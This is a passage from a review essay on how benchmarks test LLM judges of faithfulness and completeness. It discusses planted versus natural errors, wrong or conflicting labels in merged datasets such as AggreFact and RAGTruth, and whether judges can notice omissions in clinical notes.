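*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that wrong answers also tended to be longer when a model answered normally, without planted errors, and that simple measures of length often matched more sophisticated detectors. A longer answer contains more statements that could be wrong. How well length predicts errors depends on the task. *Grounding Probes* reports that in RAGTruth, length alone had an AUC of 0.71 for answers to questions, but 0.52 for summaries and 0.48 for business descriptions. A judge that learned to distrust long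 answers would gain almost nothing from it on these summaries.

*Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026) describes a category between natural and planted errors, in which a model makes its own mistakes but under conditions that make mistakes more likely. For example, one dataset's builders withheld the text that the model needed to answer. Such errors have natural wording, but they overrepresent whatever kind of mistake the conditions encourage.

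TRIVIA+ has a milder form of this problem. To find more errors, Chen and colleagues kept questions for which one model's answer shared few words with the correct answer. This could exclude subtle errors that change only a few words. But they found that detectors' AUC differed only slightly between answers with more and less overlap, so the selection probably had little effect on their results.

### The case for planting errors

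Rare errors are hard to collect from real model output. If a summarizer gives a wrong dose in one of every 1,000 summaries, a hospital would have to check about 50,000 summaries to find 50 examples. It could create 50 in an afternoon by editing correct summaries. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) makes a similar argument for planting errors, and adds that people who plant errors know exactly where each one is and can produce new items if models may have seen the old ones.

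Planted errors can also be hard to detect. In *SummExecEdit*, Thorat, Laban and Wu (2024) asked models to introduce an error into a correct summary with one small change. The model named the words to replace, supplied the replacement and explained why the result was wrong. A program then made only that change, which removes most of the clues that come from rewriting a whole answer. They also used GPT-4 Turbo to filter out simple changes to dates, numbers and words with opposites.

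Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of more than 20 models tested, judged 73.7% of the 4,241 summaries correctly. About half of the summaries contained an error, and every model missed the same 60 errors. These typically involved a wrong inference, a slight change of meaning or a detail that wasn't in the document. GPT-4 had reached 82.4% on an earlier benchmark, SummEdits, whose edits were often broader and easier to see.

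The labels in such a benchmark can be wrong. In a pilot study, two of the researchers checked edits by hand. Among the edits that were suitably small, about 6% of GPT-4 Turbo's and 8% of Claude 3 Opus's didn't make the summary wrong. If the final benchmark has a similar share, a perfect judge would score about 96% or 97%. This loss is small compared with the 26% that the best model got wrong, but it would matter for comparing much stronger judges.

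There is also some evidence that training on planted errors can help detectors find natural ones. *HalluPeer* (2026) describes detectors trained only on errors that a model had inserted into reviews of scientific papers. One detector caught all 20 genuine errors that annotators had found in 1,161 real reviews. It also flagged 22.1% of the other reviews, or about 250, so only about one in 14 of its warnings was correct. With just 20 errors, the true detection rate could be as low as 83%, and that rate excludes any subtle errors the annotators missed.

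The detectors also did about as well on errors inserted by two other models, so they hadn't simply learned one model's style. But the real errors were reviewers' mistakes, and a summarizer may make different ones.

Planting errors would be a good way for the hospital to test whether a judge can notice a wrong dose at all. If the judge misses 20 of 50 obvious ones, the hospital shouldn't rely on it to check doses. Even if it catches all 50, it may miss kinds of dosing error that the summarizer makes but nobody thought to plant.

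### Recent judges on recent answers

No public study appears to have used human labels to measure how well the leading judges of late 2026 detect natural errors by the leading generators of the same period. A few studies from this year cover parts of the question.

*Faithful by Design* (2026) examined errors in summaries of clinical trials written by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Annotators scored 51 summaries from 1 (worst) to 3 (best) on six aspects of faithfulness. The summaries scored lowest on unsupported claims, averaging 1.55, and the three models had broadly similar patterns of scores. If this holds for discharge letters, a judge would mostly need to notice claims that the letter doesn't support. That may be harder than noticing a contradiction, because the judge has to establish that a statement has no support anywhere in the letter. A benchmark made by changing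 correct details would be a poor test of that ability.

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) compared human-written summaries with those of five models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Qwen and Kimi families. Both people and LLM judges found statistically significant differences in faithfulness for all five. This suggests that LLM judges can detect an average difference between groups of summaries, but it doesn't show that they find individual errors.

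*Reliability Gated Multi-Teacher Distillation for Low Resource Abstractive Summarization* (2026) reports the most direct test of recent judges, although the summaries came from a small trained model rather than a current leading one. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 assessed the same 1,000 summaries. Claude reported hallucinations in 25.5% of them and GPT-5.2 in none. Five annotators then checked 100 cases where the judges agreed and 100 where they disagreed, without knowing which judge had given which assessment. When the judges agreed, the annotators confirmed the assessment 93% of the time. When the judges disagreed, the annotators supported Claude in 84% of cases and GPT-5.2 in 38%, so they apparently accepted both assessments in some cases.

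## Do labels from different projects mean the same thing once merged?

A pooled benchmark needs one kind of label, but the annotators of its source datasets often answered different questions. AggreFact, which Tang and colleagues built from nine datasets, converts every annotation into a yes or no on whether the summary is consistent with its article. Some of the original annotators made that judgment about the whole summary, while others scored it from 1 to 5, judged it sentence by sentence, marked the wrong words, or sorted its errors into eight types.

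### Turning scores, marks and error types into a verdict

Converting five-point scores to "faithful" or "unfaithful" labels requires a cutoff, and the cutoff can determine which judge looks better. *LLMs as Factual Reasoners* (Laban, Kryściński et al., 2023) examined a set of dialogue summaries that three annotators had each scored for consistency. GPT-4 accepted 2% of the summaries with an average score below 1.5 and 88% of those above 4.5, but only 54% of those between 3.5 and 4. PaLM 2 accepted 97% of that middle group. PaLM 2 is therefore more accurate on the middle group if a benchmark builder labels it faithful, but if the builder labels it unfaithful, GPT-4 is right on 46% and PaLM 2 on only 3%.

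When annotators have marked passages within an answer, builders usually label the whole answer unfaithful if it has even one mark. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) does this with RAGTruth's answers to questions, although the original annotators had separated subtle errors from evident ones. An answer with one slightly overstated phrase therefore gets the same label as an answer that contradicts its source throughout.

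Benchmarks differ on which types of error make a summary unfaithful. The annotators of Polytope, one of AggreFact's sources, marked omissions and repetitions as well as inaccuracies. SummaC counted summaries with omissions or repetitions as inconsistent. In AggreFact, Tang and colleagues count them as consistent, because leaving something out doesn't make the rest unfaithful. A judge that accepts an accurate but incomplete summary is therefore wrong on SummaC and right on AggreFact, even though both use the same annotations.

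### One sentence under three sets of instructions

Projects differ most in how they label statements that are true but don't appear in the context. For example, one news article says that the Booker Prize is in its 46th year but doesn't give the calendar year. A model's summary calls it the 2014 prize, which is correct, but a reader can confirm this only by knowing when the prize began.

Three recent projects have different rules for a sentence that is supported by outside knowledge but not by the source text alone. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats the context as the only evidence, so a true statement that the context doesn't support is unfaithful. *FaithBench* (Bao and colleagues) labels additions "benign" if they go beyond the text but world knowledge or common sense supports them, and counts them as faithful when scoring detectors. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding,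 Luo and colleagues, 2025) labels a sentence "Out-Dependent" if it follows from the document only with the help of outside knowledge, and leaves these sentences out of its yes-or-no test.

| Instructions | Label for "2014" | In a yes-or-no test |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Not in context | Unfaithful |
| Bao and colleagues | Benign | Faithful |
| Ding and colleagues | Out-Dependent | Left out |

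The labels in the table follow from each project's definitions, but FaithBench's annotators marked this sentence as fully consistent. Ding and colleagues consider that a mistake under FaithBench's own rules, though the yes-or-no verdict is the same with either label.

Such sentences are common. Ding and colleagues labelled 2,044 sentences from summaries, including new ones by GPT-5, and found that 15% were unfaithful and another 9% were Out-Dependent. Of GPT-5's sentences, 6% were unfaithful and 16% were either Out-Dependent or ambiguous, probably nearly all Out-Dependent. Counting Out-Dependent sentences as errors would therefore raise GPT-5's error rate from 6% to roughly 20%. The choice of what to count can also change how generators rank. On FaithBench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks fourth of ten models if only clearly unwanted errors count, but joint seventh if questionable and benign ones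 count too.

Ding and colleagues gave five LLM judges, including GPT-5, the full definitions, but the judges still labelled most Out-Dependent sentences as faithful. That labelling would suit a hospital that accepts "the diabetes drug metformin" where the letter says only "metformin", but it would be a problem if the summary added a diagnosis of diabetes that the letter never mentions, since doctors also prescribe metformin for other conditions.

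### Where projects contradicted each other

When Tang and colleagues removed duplicates from AggreFact, they found 100 summaries with opposite labels in different source datasets. FRANK and XSumFaith shared 98 of these, and FRANK and SummEval shared the other two. FRANK has 1,000 model-written XSum summaries, so its labels conflict with XSumFaith's on at least 9.8% of the summaries they share. The two projects also described errors differently. After Tang and colleagues mapped both sets of error types to a common list, the mix of types still differed greatly between the two projects for the same summaries.

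Tang and colleagues settled the 100 conflicts by their own judgment, giving each of those summaries a single label. Most summaries in the rest of the benchmark have a label from only one project, so they had no conflicts to settle, but another project might have reversed a similar share of those labels.

Agreement between annotators within each project also varied. The reported kappas run from 0.34, for crowd workers judging sentences from XSum summaries, to 0.81, for a team of researchers and graduate students judging names and other entities. Three of the nine datasets have no reported kappa. Expertise doesn't guarantee agreement, since two experts who labelled individual words for the CLIFF dataset reached only 0.35 and 0.45. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because agreeing on a word is a different task from agreeing on a summary.

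XSumFaith's annotators agreed well, with a kappa of 0.80, yet most of the conflicts involve their labels. High agreement shows that a team applied its rule consistently, but another team can consistently apply a different rule.

### How many labels are wrong?

*LLMs as Factual Reasoners* includes an early check of AggreFact's labels. GPT-4 reported errors in 101 summaries labeled consistent in the benchmark, and an annotator who read its explanations found that it had correctly identified at least one error in 80 of the summaries. The paper concludes that at least 6% of the labels were wrong, though its introduction gives a figure above 7%. The check covered only errors that the original annotators had missed, not summaries they had wrongly marked as inconsistent.

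In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) looked for labeling mistakes in both directions. They took 160 items from each of four datasets in the TRUE benchmark and had four language models label them. Two of the researchers then rechecked the items where the models' combined verdict differed from the original label. They found that 6.2% to 21.2% of the sampled labels were wrong, depending on the dataset. The rate was 16.9% for XSumFaith, which TRUE lists under another name.

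In a larger check, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, sampled from all eleven datasets in LLM-AggreFact and from three others, which contain scientific claims, claims that combine several Wikipedia pages, and complex material such as financial tables. A language model first removed the roughly 42% of candidate statements that were too vague to check. After further filtering, 1,749 items remained, about half of them labelled as supported.

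Four models (o3-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B) checked every item, and for 40% of the items at least one disagreed with the label. GPT-4o mini then assessed the models' explanations for completeness, logic and soundness, which left 344 items with a well-argued objection to the label. Two reviewers, drawn from a group of five of the paper's authors, judged whether the model's reasoning on each item was correct and whether anything was debatable. If both found nothing debatable, the label was counted as wrong when they agreed that the reasoning was correct, and the model was counted as wrong when they agreed that it was incorrect. All other items counted as ambiguous.

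The two reviewers initially agreed on only 52.4% of the items, so the team rechecked the disagreements to remove slips. They then classed 117 items as mislabelled (6.7% of the 1,749), 159 as ambiguous (9.1%) and 68 as model errors. Only one in five of the models' well-argued objections to gold labels was clearly mistaken.

Seo and colleagues corrected the wrong labels and moved the ambiguous items to a separate set, GrayFacts. The cleaned benchmark is called ClearFacts. They then compared nine judges by macro-F1 over the two labels, supported and unsupported. These were the top five before cleaning:

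| Judge | Before cleaning | After cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1st) | 86.0 (1st) |
| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 (2nd) | 81.2 (5th) |
| o1 | 72.7 (3rd) | 85.4 (2nd) |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs | 70.8 (4th) | 82.9 (3rd) |
| Llama 3.3 70B, trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs | 69.7 (5th) | 81.7 (4th) |

MiniCheck, a small model trained for fact-checking, went from slightly ahead of o1 to four points behind it. In the samples from AggreFact's CNN/DailyMail summaries, the number labelled unsupported fell from 47 to 21. The annotators of those summaries had apparently been too strict in many cases, though the 2023 check had shown that they also missed errors.

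### When models choose which labels to review

People saw only labels that at least one of the four screening models had rejected, so a wrong label that all four accepted stayed in the benchmark. Cleaning also tends to raise the scores of judges whose verdicts resemble those of the screening models, because it removes or reverses only labels that those models disagreed with.

Seo and colleagues left the four screening models out of the ranking for this reason. They acknowledge that uninspected errors may remain. They also warn against applying their combined figure of 16% to the full source datasets, because they had filtered and balanced the sample.

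Leaving out four models doesn't remove the whole advantage. OpenAI, for example, made both o1 and two of the screening models. But the Qwen and Claude models, whose developers had no model in the screen, gained 10 to 12 points from the cleaning, compared with 13 for o1 and 8 for MiniCheck. So a shared developer is unlikely to be the main reason for MiniCheck's fall. General-purpose models may still judge similarly whoever built them, so the size of the fall is less certain than its direction.

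The same selection explains some strange results on GrayFacts, where Seo and colleagues kept the original labels. The macro-F1 was 9.4 for o1 and 30.9 for MiniCheck, the highest of the nine. An item could enter GrayFacts only if at least one strong model had rejected its label, so similar models were bound to score badly. Seo and colleagues suggest that the source datasets treat ambiguous cases differently, which may also be part of the reason. A better sign of real ambiguity than these scores is that o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed with each other on 85.3% of the clear items but only 69.2% of the ambiguous ones.

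### The revisions of RAGTruth

Yu and colleagues revised a larger share of labels when they rechecked 2,675 answers from RAGTruth's test data. A language model flagged 1,546 answers (58%) on which it disagreed with the original annotations. Two of the researchers independently reviewed each flagged answer, discussed their disagreements, and decided the new labels. The revision changed 1,546 answers, 676 of which originally had no marked errors, and the number of unfaithful answers grew by a factor of 1.68.

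The paper gives 1,546 as both the number of answers flagged and the number changed. If both are right, the reviewers changed every answer the model flagged, whereas the reviewers in Seo and colleagues' study overruled the model in 68 of 344 cases. This is more plausible because one extra mark is enough for an answer to count as changed, but the reviewers may also have relied too much on the model.

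Yu and colleagues also checked 70 of the 1,129 answers that the model hadn't flagged and found that more than 98% were correctly labelled, which means at most one mistake. With one mistake in a sample of 70, the true error rate among the unflagged answers could still be almost 8%.

Some of the new marks correct plain oversights. For example, one article says that 100 people fell ill (95 passengers and five crew), but the answer says 100 passengers and five crew. Other new marks depend on how strict the rule is. One answer calls a country a common route to a destination, but the source says only that it is the easiest place to enter from. Such generalizations make up 39% of the 3,540 new marks, while inconsistencies in numbers or logic make up 25%.

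Seo and colleagues had found much less wrong with RAGTruth. Their sample had 50 supported and 50 unsupported statements before review, and 50 supported, 43 unsupported and seven ambiguous statements afterward. But the two projects examined different material. In a separate trial, their filter for vague statements kept only 15 of 100 RAGTruth statements, so the sample Seo and colleagues reviewed probably lacked many of the loosely worded claims that a strict reader would mark.

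An earlier revision, RAGTruth++, covers 408 answers. Two annotators reviewed them independently, and the number of marked errors rose from 86 to 865. Yu and colleagues tested their detector on both RAGTruth++ and their own revision. Replacing GPT-4o mini with GLM-4.7 in the detector raised its F1 from 0.776 to 0.887 on RAGTruth++, but lowered it from 0.845 to 0.795 on their own revision. Which model scores higher thus depends on the revision, though the two revisions also cover different tasks.

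Language models made some of the newer labels, without human review of every answer. *LEMON* (2026) keeps RAGTruth's human labels for three older generators and adds answers from three newer ones, labelled by Qwen2.5-32B. A sample check found that Qwen's main fault was marking too much. If a detector scores differently on the newer generators' answers, the cause could be the errors in those answers or the change of annotator.

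*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) shows how far models' labels can differ from people's. Three LLM judges assessed 176 answers in which RAGTruth's annotators had found no errors. A Qwen model labeled 74.4% of them unfaithful, a Llama model 78.4% and a Gemma model 97.7%. The paper notes that its data can't show who was right. Yu and colleagues' figures imply that their reviewers overturned about 40% of RAGTruth's clean labels. If a similar share of these 176 labels is wrong, the original annotators missed errors in many answers, but the three judges also labeled many faithful answers unfaithful.

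### Why more data doesn't help, and what does

A label is simply wrong if its own annotators would withdraw it on a second look. In one of the datasets that Nahum and colleagues checked, the context names Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee in 2016, and the label for "She is the nominee in 2016" was "inconsistent". Suppose a share $e$ of the labels is wrong at random, and a judge's true accuracy is $a$. Its measured accuracy is then

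$$a(1-e) + (1-a)\,e$$

With 6.7% of the labels wrong, a judge that is right 95% of the time scores 89%, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 85%. Labelling more items in the same way would make these scores more precise, but no closer to the judges' true accuracy.

Random mistakes in the labels leave the two judges in the right order, but a judge trained on similar labels may have learned the annotators' mistakes. If the 90% judge repeated every one of them, it would score 96.7% and overtake the better judge. Something like this may have happened in Nahum and colleagues' test, where a small model trained on other items from the same datasets ranked second of nine by the original labels and eighth by the corrected ones. The way labels were selected for correction also contributed to the drop, since corrections could only move labels towards the language models' combined verdict.

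Fixing wrong labels requires people to check them. Models can reduce the work by flagging suspicious items, but reviewers should also see a random sample of the unflagged items, without knowing which items were flagged.

Careful people who follow the same rule can still disagree about a label. Ding and colleagues give the example of a summary stating that a factory was "relocated from Xiamen due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The source article puts the protests in 2007 and the move later, so the sentence is faithful if "in 2007" refers to the protests but not if it refers to the move.

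FaithBench has a "questionable" label for cases where people may disagree. Its annotators' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance), was 0.748 for summaries that were either consistent or clearly unwanted. It fell to 0.679 when benign cases counted as consistent, and to 0.58 when questionable ones formed a third category. These figures were measured after the annotators had discussed their disagreements, and agreement before that was as low as zero in places.

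Some cases labeled "questionable" are not really open to dispute. One summary says a golfer tied a record by scoring two holes-in-one, but the record in the article was for five holes-in-one by all players combined in one day. Two of FaithBench's four annotators labeled this questionable, while Ding and colleagues classify it as an error.

If the label in a disputed case is effectively a coin flip, no judge can average more than half right on such cases. With 9.1% of the items in dispute, even an ideal judge would average about 95.5% overall. Extra annotators can show how evenly opinion is divided, but they can't make one answer correct. Benchmark builders can record the votes and either score disputed items separately or accept both verdicts. A hospital can send disputed cases to a person. Ding and colleagues tested accepting only sentences that GPT-5, with access to relevant web pages,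 labeled as explicitly supported. More than 60% of all sentences could be accepted this way, and fewer than 4% of the accepted sentences were unfaithful.

Two projects that define faithfulness differently can give the same text different labels and both be correct. Merging their datasets mixes the definitions, so the average score no longer measures how well a judge follows any one of them. Benchmark builders can fix this by choosing one definition and converting the original annotations to it. This is possible where annotators recorded enough detail, as in CLIFF, which has a separate label for world knowledge. If a dataset has only yes-or-no labels, someone has to relabel the borderline items. Completeness labels need the same treatment, because projects also differ on what an answer should contain.

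## Why is completeness covered less well than faithfulness?

ContextualJudgeBench has 501 pairs that test completeness and 500 that test faithfulness, but the completeness pairs come from only five source datasets, while the faithfulness pairs come from ten. Other collections are more uneven. LLM-AggreFact has no completeness labels. *UniSumEval* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2024) compares ten earlier sets of rated summaries, of which six cover only faithfulness and one covers only completeness.

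Completeness is covered less well than faithfulness partly because it costs more to assess. In *Improving Contextual Faithfulness of Large Language Models via Retrieval Heads-Induced Optimization*, Huang, Feng and colleagues (2025) combined five datasets into a test of how faithfully models answer questions. They used an automatic detector to score every answer for faithfulness, but relied on people to rate completeness, and only for 200 answers.

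In medicine, missing information is at least as common a fault as invented information. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch et al., 2026) cites a study in which clinicians reviewed 147 AI summaries of patient charts and flagged 46 omissions but only five hallucinations. In another study it cites, 47% of GPT-4's emergency department summaries had omissions and 42% had hallucinations. The ratio depends on the summaries and on what reviewers count, but a hospital that tests its judge only on faithfulness could be ignoring the more frequent problem.

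### Deciding what should be there

To check faithfulness, a judge can take each statement in the summary and look for support in the letter. An omission leaves no statement to look up, so the judge has to read the whole letter, decide which facts matter, and check whether the summary contains them. Which facts matter depends on the reader. A family doctor taking over a patient's care needs the new drug doses, while a surgeon planning a second operation may care more about what happened in the first.

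One way to make this decision explicit is to write it down as a list of key facts. Song and colleagues define a key fact as a concise sentence with a single piece of information, involving at most two or three people, places or things. If $K$ is the list, a summary's completeness is

$$\text{Completeness} = \frac{\text{number of facts in } K \text{ that the summary supports}}{\text{number of facts in } K}$$

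In their example, a summary supports three of four key facts and scores 75%. The result depends entirely on the list. Suppose one annotator thinks a discharge letter has ten key facts, and a second annotator considers only six of those ten important. They check the same two summaries:

| | First annotator's list | Second annotator's list |
|---|---|---|
| Summary A | 6 of 10 (0.60) | 5 of 6 (0.83) |
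| Summary B | 7 of 10 (0.70) | 3 of 6 (0.50) |

Both annotators read the summaries correctly but disagree about which is more complete. A benchmark pair made from these summaries would get the opposite gold label if the builders used one annotator's list instead of the other's.

The formula also gives every fact the same weight, so leaving out a blood thinner lowers the score as much as leaving out the date of a routine appointment. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Weights would help only if people could agree on them. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a study of clinical notes, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) had pairs of language models grade how serious it would be to omit particular details. One pair barely agreed without written criteria (a kappa of 0.18). Kappa was 0.66 with a written rubric, although that comparison used a different pair of models and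 more items.

Once a list of key facts exists, annotators can agree fairly well about completeness. In *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025), three people decided whether each key fact appeared in a summary. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.79, compared with 0.58 when they checked sentences for faithfulness. They could see a model's verdict on each match, which may have raised their agreement on key facts. In UniSumEval, agreement was about the same for key facts (0.58) and faithfulness (0.60).

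The lists are harder to agree on. UniSumEval used one procedure for every kind of text, while Min and colleagues chose categories for each field, such as decisions and proposals for meetings, or background and public statements for news. Two language processing specialists compared lists for 150 documents and preferred the field-specific ones 75% of the time, but their agreement with each other was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.48. Even a field-specific list can be wrong for a given reader. Min and colleagues point out that one summary of a medical paper might focus on treatments and another on how a disease spreads.

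### What different completeness labels record

The datasets that builders reuse for completeness record different things:

| Kind of label | Example | Who decides what is needed | What the label records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key facts written by people | REALSumm, used in FineSurE | The people who write the list | Share of listed facts present |
| Key facts drafted by a model | UniSumEval | GPT-4 Turbo, then other models and crowd workers | Share of listed facts present |
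| Ranking | InstruSum | Each annotator, guided by a specific request | Place among five summaries |
| Error mark | QA-Feedback | Each annotator | Whether important information is missing |
| Nuggets | TREC evaluations of search systems | Depends on the evaluation | Which required facts are present |

Nuggets are much like key facts: short pieces of information that a good answer should contain.

InstruSum's scores for missing information, which run from 1 to 5, are based on ranks rather than ratings on a fixed scale. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2023) explain in *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* that annotators ranked five summaries of the same article. Each summary's score is 5 minus the number of summaries ranked above it, so even the best of five poor summaries would get a 5.

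Liu and colleagues had first tried a rating scale, but annotators agreed too little. Agreement on the rankings was also low, with an alpha of 0.22, or 0.37 after conversion to pairwise comparisons. Agreement on factual errors was even lower, at 0.02, probably in part because errors were rare. But the annotators had marked the words they considered wrong, so the researchers could check those words against the article, and they found the annotations 88.4% accurate. A ranking for missing information has no marked words to check, so anyone who doubts it has to read the article and rank the summaries again.

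### What the completeness pairs in ContextualJudgeBench test

In some question pairs, the worse answer is an LFRQA answer that a model edited. Xu and colleagues told the model to replace one or more cited passages with "unnecessary or redundant details" about the remaining passages. The gold label is therefore correct only if the model removed something the reader needed.

The edited answer also has less of the necessary information and more padding than the original. A judge could pick the original because the edited one is padded, without noticing the omission. This is an inference from the instructions, and Xu and colleagues didn't test for it. The padding could also make a judge pick the edited answer, since judges tend to favor wordy answers. Either way, a score on these pairs doesn't measure only whether a judge notices omissions.

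One pair in this split shows that whether an answer is complete can depend on what the reader needs. The question is what the legal age is to own a pistol in Michigan. The better answer gives 18 for buying from a private seller and 21 for buying from a federally licensed dealer. The worse answer gives only 18, which is complete for someone who just wants the minimum age but misleading for a 19-year-old who plans to buy from a licensed dealer.

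All 251 summary pairs use existing ratings, but they come from only 171 texts. If results on pairs that share a text have a correlation of 0.5, the 251 pairs give about as much information as 203 independent ones. The texts are also fairly short, averaging 1,066 tokens, compared with 1,754 in the faithfulness split for summaries. That is unfortunate because summaries of long texts leave out the most. In UniSumEval, average completeness was 67.0% for short non-dialogue texts but 31.7% for long ones, while faithfulness hardly changed, at 92.1% and 93.1%.

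Both completeness splits exclude unfaithful answers, so they leave out a choice users often face, between a complete answer with an error and a faithful answer with an omission. Suppose one summary of a discharge letter lists every drug but gets the date of an old appointment wrong, while another contains no errors but omits a blood thinner. Under the benchmark's fixed order of criteria, the second summary wins, though many doctors would prefer the first. Some of the faithfulness pairs may include this choice, but their scores aren't published separately.

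The filter also relies on the faithfulness labels being accurate. Two specialists relabelled 624 sentences from UniSumEval for Min and colleagues, and the original labels had a balanced accuracy of only 80% against the new ones. Some summaries with errors could therefore have passed the filter, which would make some of the gold labels wrong.

FineSurE's faithfulness and completeness labels come from different datasets, because Song and colleagues found no single dataset with the detailed labels they needed for both. Xu and colleagues list FineSurE as a source of completeness pairs, which need both kinds of label, but they don't explain how they obtained both for the same summaries.

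### Facts that nobody listed

Search engine researchers have long reused human judgments, and they face a similar problem with incomplete lists. In the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of search evaluations, a collection can contain millions of documents, so assessors usually judge only the ones that the participating systems ranked highest. People who later reuse the judgments usually count unjudged documents as irrelevant, so a new system gets no credit for finding good documents that all the earlier systems missed.

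The same can happen with facts. In *Auto-Judge*, a resource for testing LLM judges on search-based answers, Farzi, Hagen and colleagues (2026) describe three sources for a list of nuggets: a language model's own knowledge, source passages, or existing answers. Suppose a list based on existing answers has ten facts. An old system's answer contains eight of them, and a new system's answer contains seven, plus three equally important facts that nobody listed. The old answer scores higher, 0.80 to 0.70. If assessors add the three new facts to the list, the new answer scores higher, with 10 of 13 (0.77) to the old answer's 8 of 13 (0.62).

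This gives a judge benchmark a wrong gold label. A judge that gives credit for the three extra facts would prefer the new answer, and the benchmark would count that as a mistake. Newer generators are more likely to produce such answers, so the problem could grow as a source dataset ages.

For UniSumEval, GPT-4 Turbo drafted the key facts, and three other models filtered them by majority vote. Crowd workers then checked the remaining 2,673 facts and kept 2,509. They were asked only to accept or reject facts, so a summary could not gain credit for an important fact that GPT-4 Turbo had overlooked.

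The evidence is mixed on whether a model that drafts the list of key facts might also have an advantage when it writes summaries, because it would tend to select the same facts for both. GPT-4 Turbo had the highest completeness of UniSumEval's nine summarizers, at 66.3%, which fits this explanation. But in the newer dataset from Min and colleagues, GPT-4o drafted the key facts and came fourth in English with 50.0%, behind Gemini 1.5 Pro with 54.8%. GPT-4 Turbo may simply have been the most thorough summarizer in UniSumEval.

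The most direct remedy is to collect new judgments. Farzi and colleagues note that earlier tests of LLM judges often used the outputs of systems from old collections, so it is unclear whether the results hold for modern systems. They instead take current systems' answers from ongoing evaluations such as TREC 2025 and run the judges before the human assessments come out, so developers cannot have trained the judges on those assessments. A smaller team could keep its old list of facts but let annotators add important ones from new answers, then rescore all the answers on the longer list.

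### Can judges notice what is missing?

Fox and colleagues provide the clearest recent test, using notes that record conversations between doctors and patients. Each of their 500 pairs consists of a correct note and a copy with one planted error. In 298 pairs, the copy lacks a fact from the conversation, and in 202 it has something added or changed. They counted how often a judge gave the flawed note the lower score, where guessing gives 0.5:

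| Error in the note | Range across eight judge designs |
|---|---|
| Added or altered content | 0.79 to 0.94 |
| Omitted fact | 0.50 to 0.63 |

Rewording the prompt, combining several votes and optimizing the prompt automatically did not make the judges usable for finding omissions in single notes. Having a model first list the facts in the conversation and then check whether each one was in the note helped more. A version that checked each fact separately flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the correct notes. A version that did everything in a single prompt flagged 36.9% and 6.2%, so it still missed almost two thirds of the notes with omissions. Both versions failed when the note still mentioned the removed fact elsewhere.

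The researchers planted these errors and took the pairs with added or altered content from an earlier stage of the project. That could exaggerate the gap, but for the best design the gap grew slightly when they used only the omission pairs they had built in a uniform way. The lead author works at Composo, an AI evaluation company with an interest in showing that ordinary judges fall short. People don't seem to have the same weakness. Fox and colleagues cite another study in which doctors reviewing notes caught planted omissions about as often as other errors.

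Studies of general summaries point the other way. Min and colleagues measured the correlation between four judges' scores and human scores:

| Judge | Faithfulness, English | Completeness, English | Faithfulness, Chinese | Completeness, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.65 |
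| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.76 |

The judges did better on completeness in seven of the eight comparisons. Lee and colleagues had similar results with GPT-4 Turbo, whose scores matched people's more closely on completeness than on faithfulness in seven of nine fields.

The two sets of results probably differ because they measure different abilities. Summaries vary much more in completeness than in faithfulness. UniSumEval's nine summarizers averaged between 34% and 66% on completeness, but between 80% and 97% on faithfulness. A judge can therefore match human completeness scores reasonably well by telling a thin summary from a thorough one, perhaps partly by length. The clinical test requires it to distinguish two notes that are identical except for one fact. A hospital checking whether a summary omits a blood thinner needs the second ability, and a high correlation with human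 scores on ordinary summaries is weak evidence that a judge has it.

A list of facts also helps with ordinary summaries. On REALSumm, GPT-4's completeness scores correlated at 0.69 with human scores when Song and colleagues gave it the human-written key facts. This figure overstates GPT-4's ability because the human scores are based on the same list. When GPT-4 wrote the list itself, the correlation was still 0.57, compared with 0.31 for an older method that used GPT-4 to score the summary as a whole. The comparison somewhat favors the lists because the older method rated coherence rather than completeness.

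An apparent exception may fit the same pattern. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 agreed closely with experts when it marked omissions and other faults in answers to clinical tasks. But the prompt included the correct answer to each task, so o3 could compare the answers with it.

Human-written summaries omit things too, which limits their use as a list of what a summary should contain. Fox and colleagues audited 98 notes by clinicians from two public collections and found that every note differed materially from its conversation, with an average of 10.7 material differences per note in the first collection and 7.1 in the second. More than half of the differences in the first collection were missing facts. Their standard was stricter than ordinary practice, since a good note can leave out some of what a patient says. Still, a benchmark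 builder who treats such a note as a complete list would penalize a summary for including a fact that the clinician forgot.

Lin and colleagues instead learned what matters from many human summaries. They trained a small model on records from 5,000 hospital admissions to predict which sentences a clinician would cover in a summary. For a new admission, the model picks the 100 top-ranked sentences, and a language model checks whether the AI summary covers them. In a test on 25 summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro, two clinicians reviewed the ten most likely omissions for each summary. At least one clinician confirmed an average of 5.6 of the ten, compared with 3.3 when a language model chose the important sentences.

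A hospital with years of its own discharge summaries could use this method without writing key facts by hand. However, a model that learns from clinicians' habits won't flag information they routinely leave out. The test also can't show how many omissions the method missed, because the clinicians reviewed only the candidates the two systems found.

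## Does a high score show skill or familiarity with the source data?

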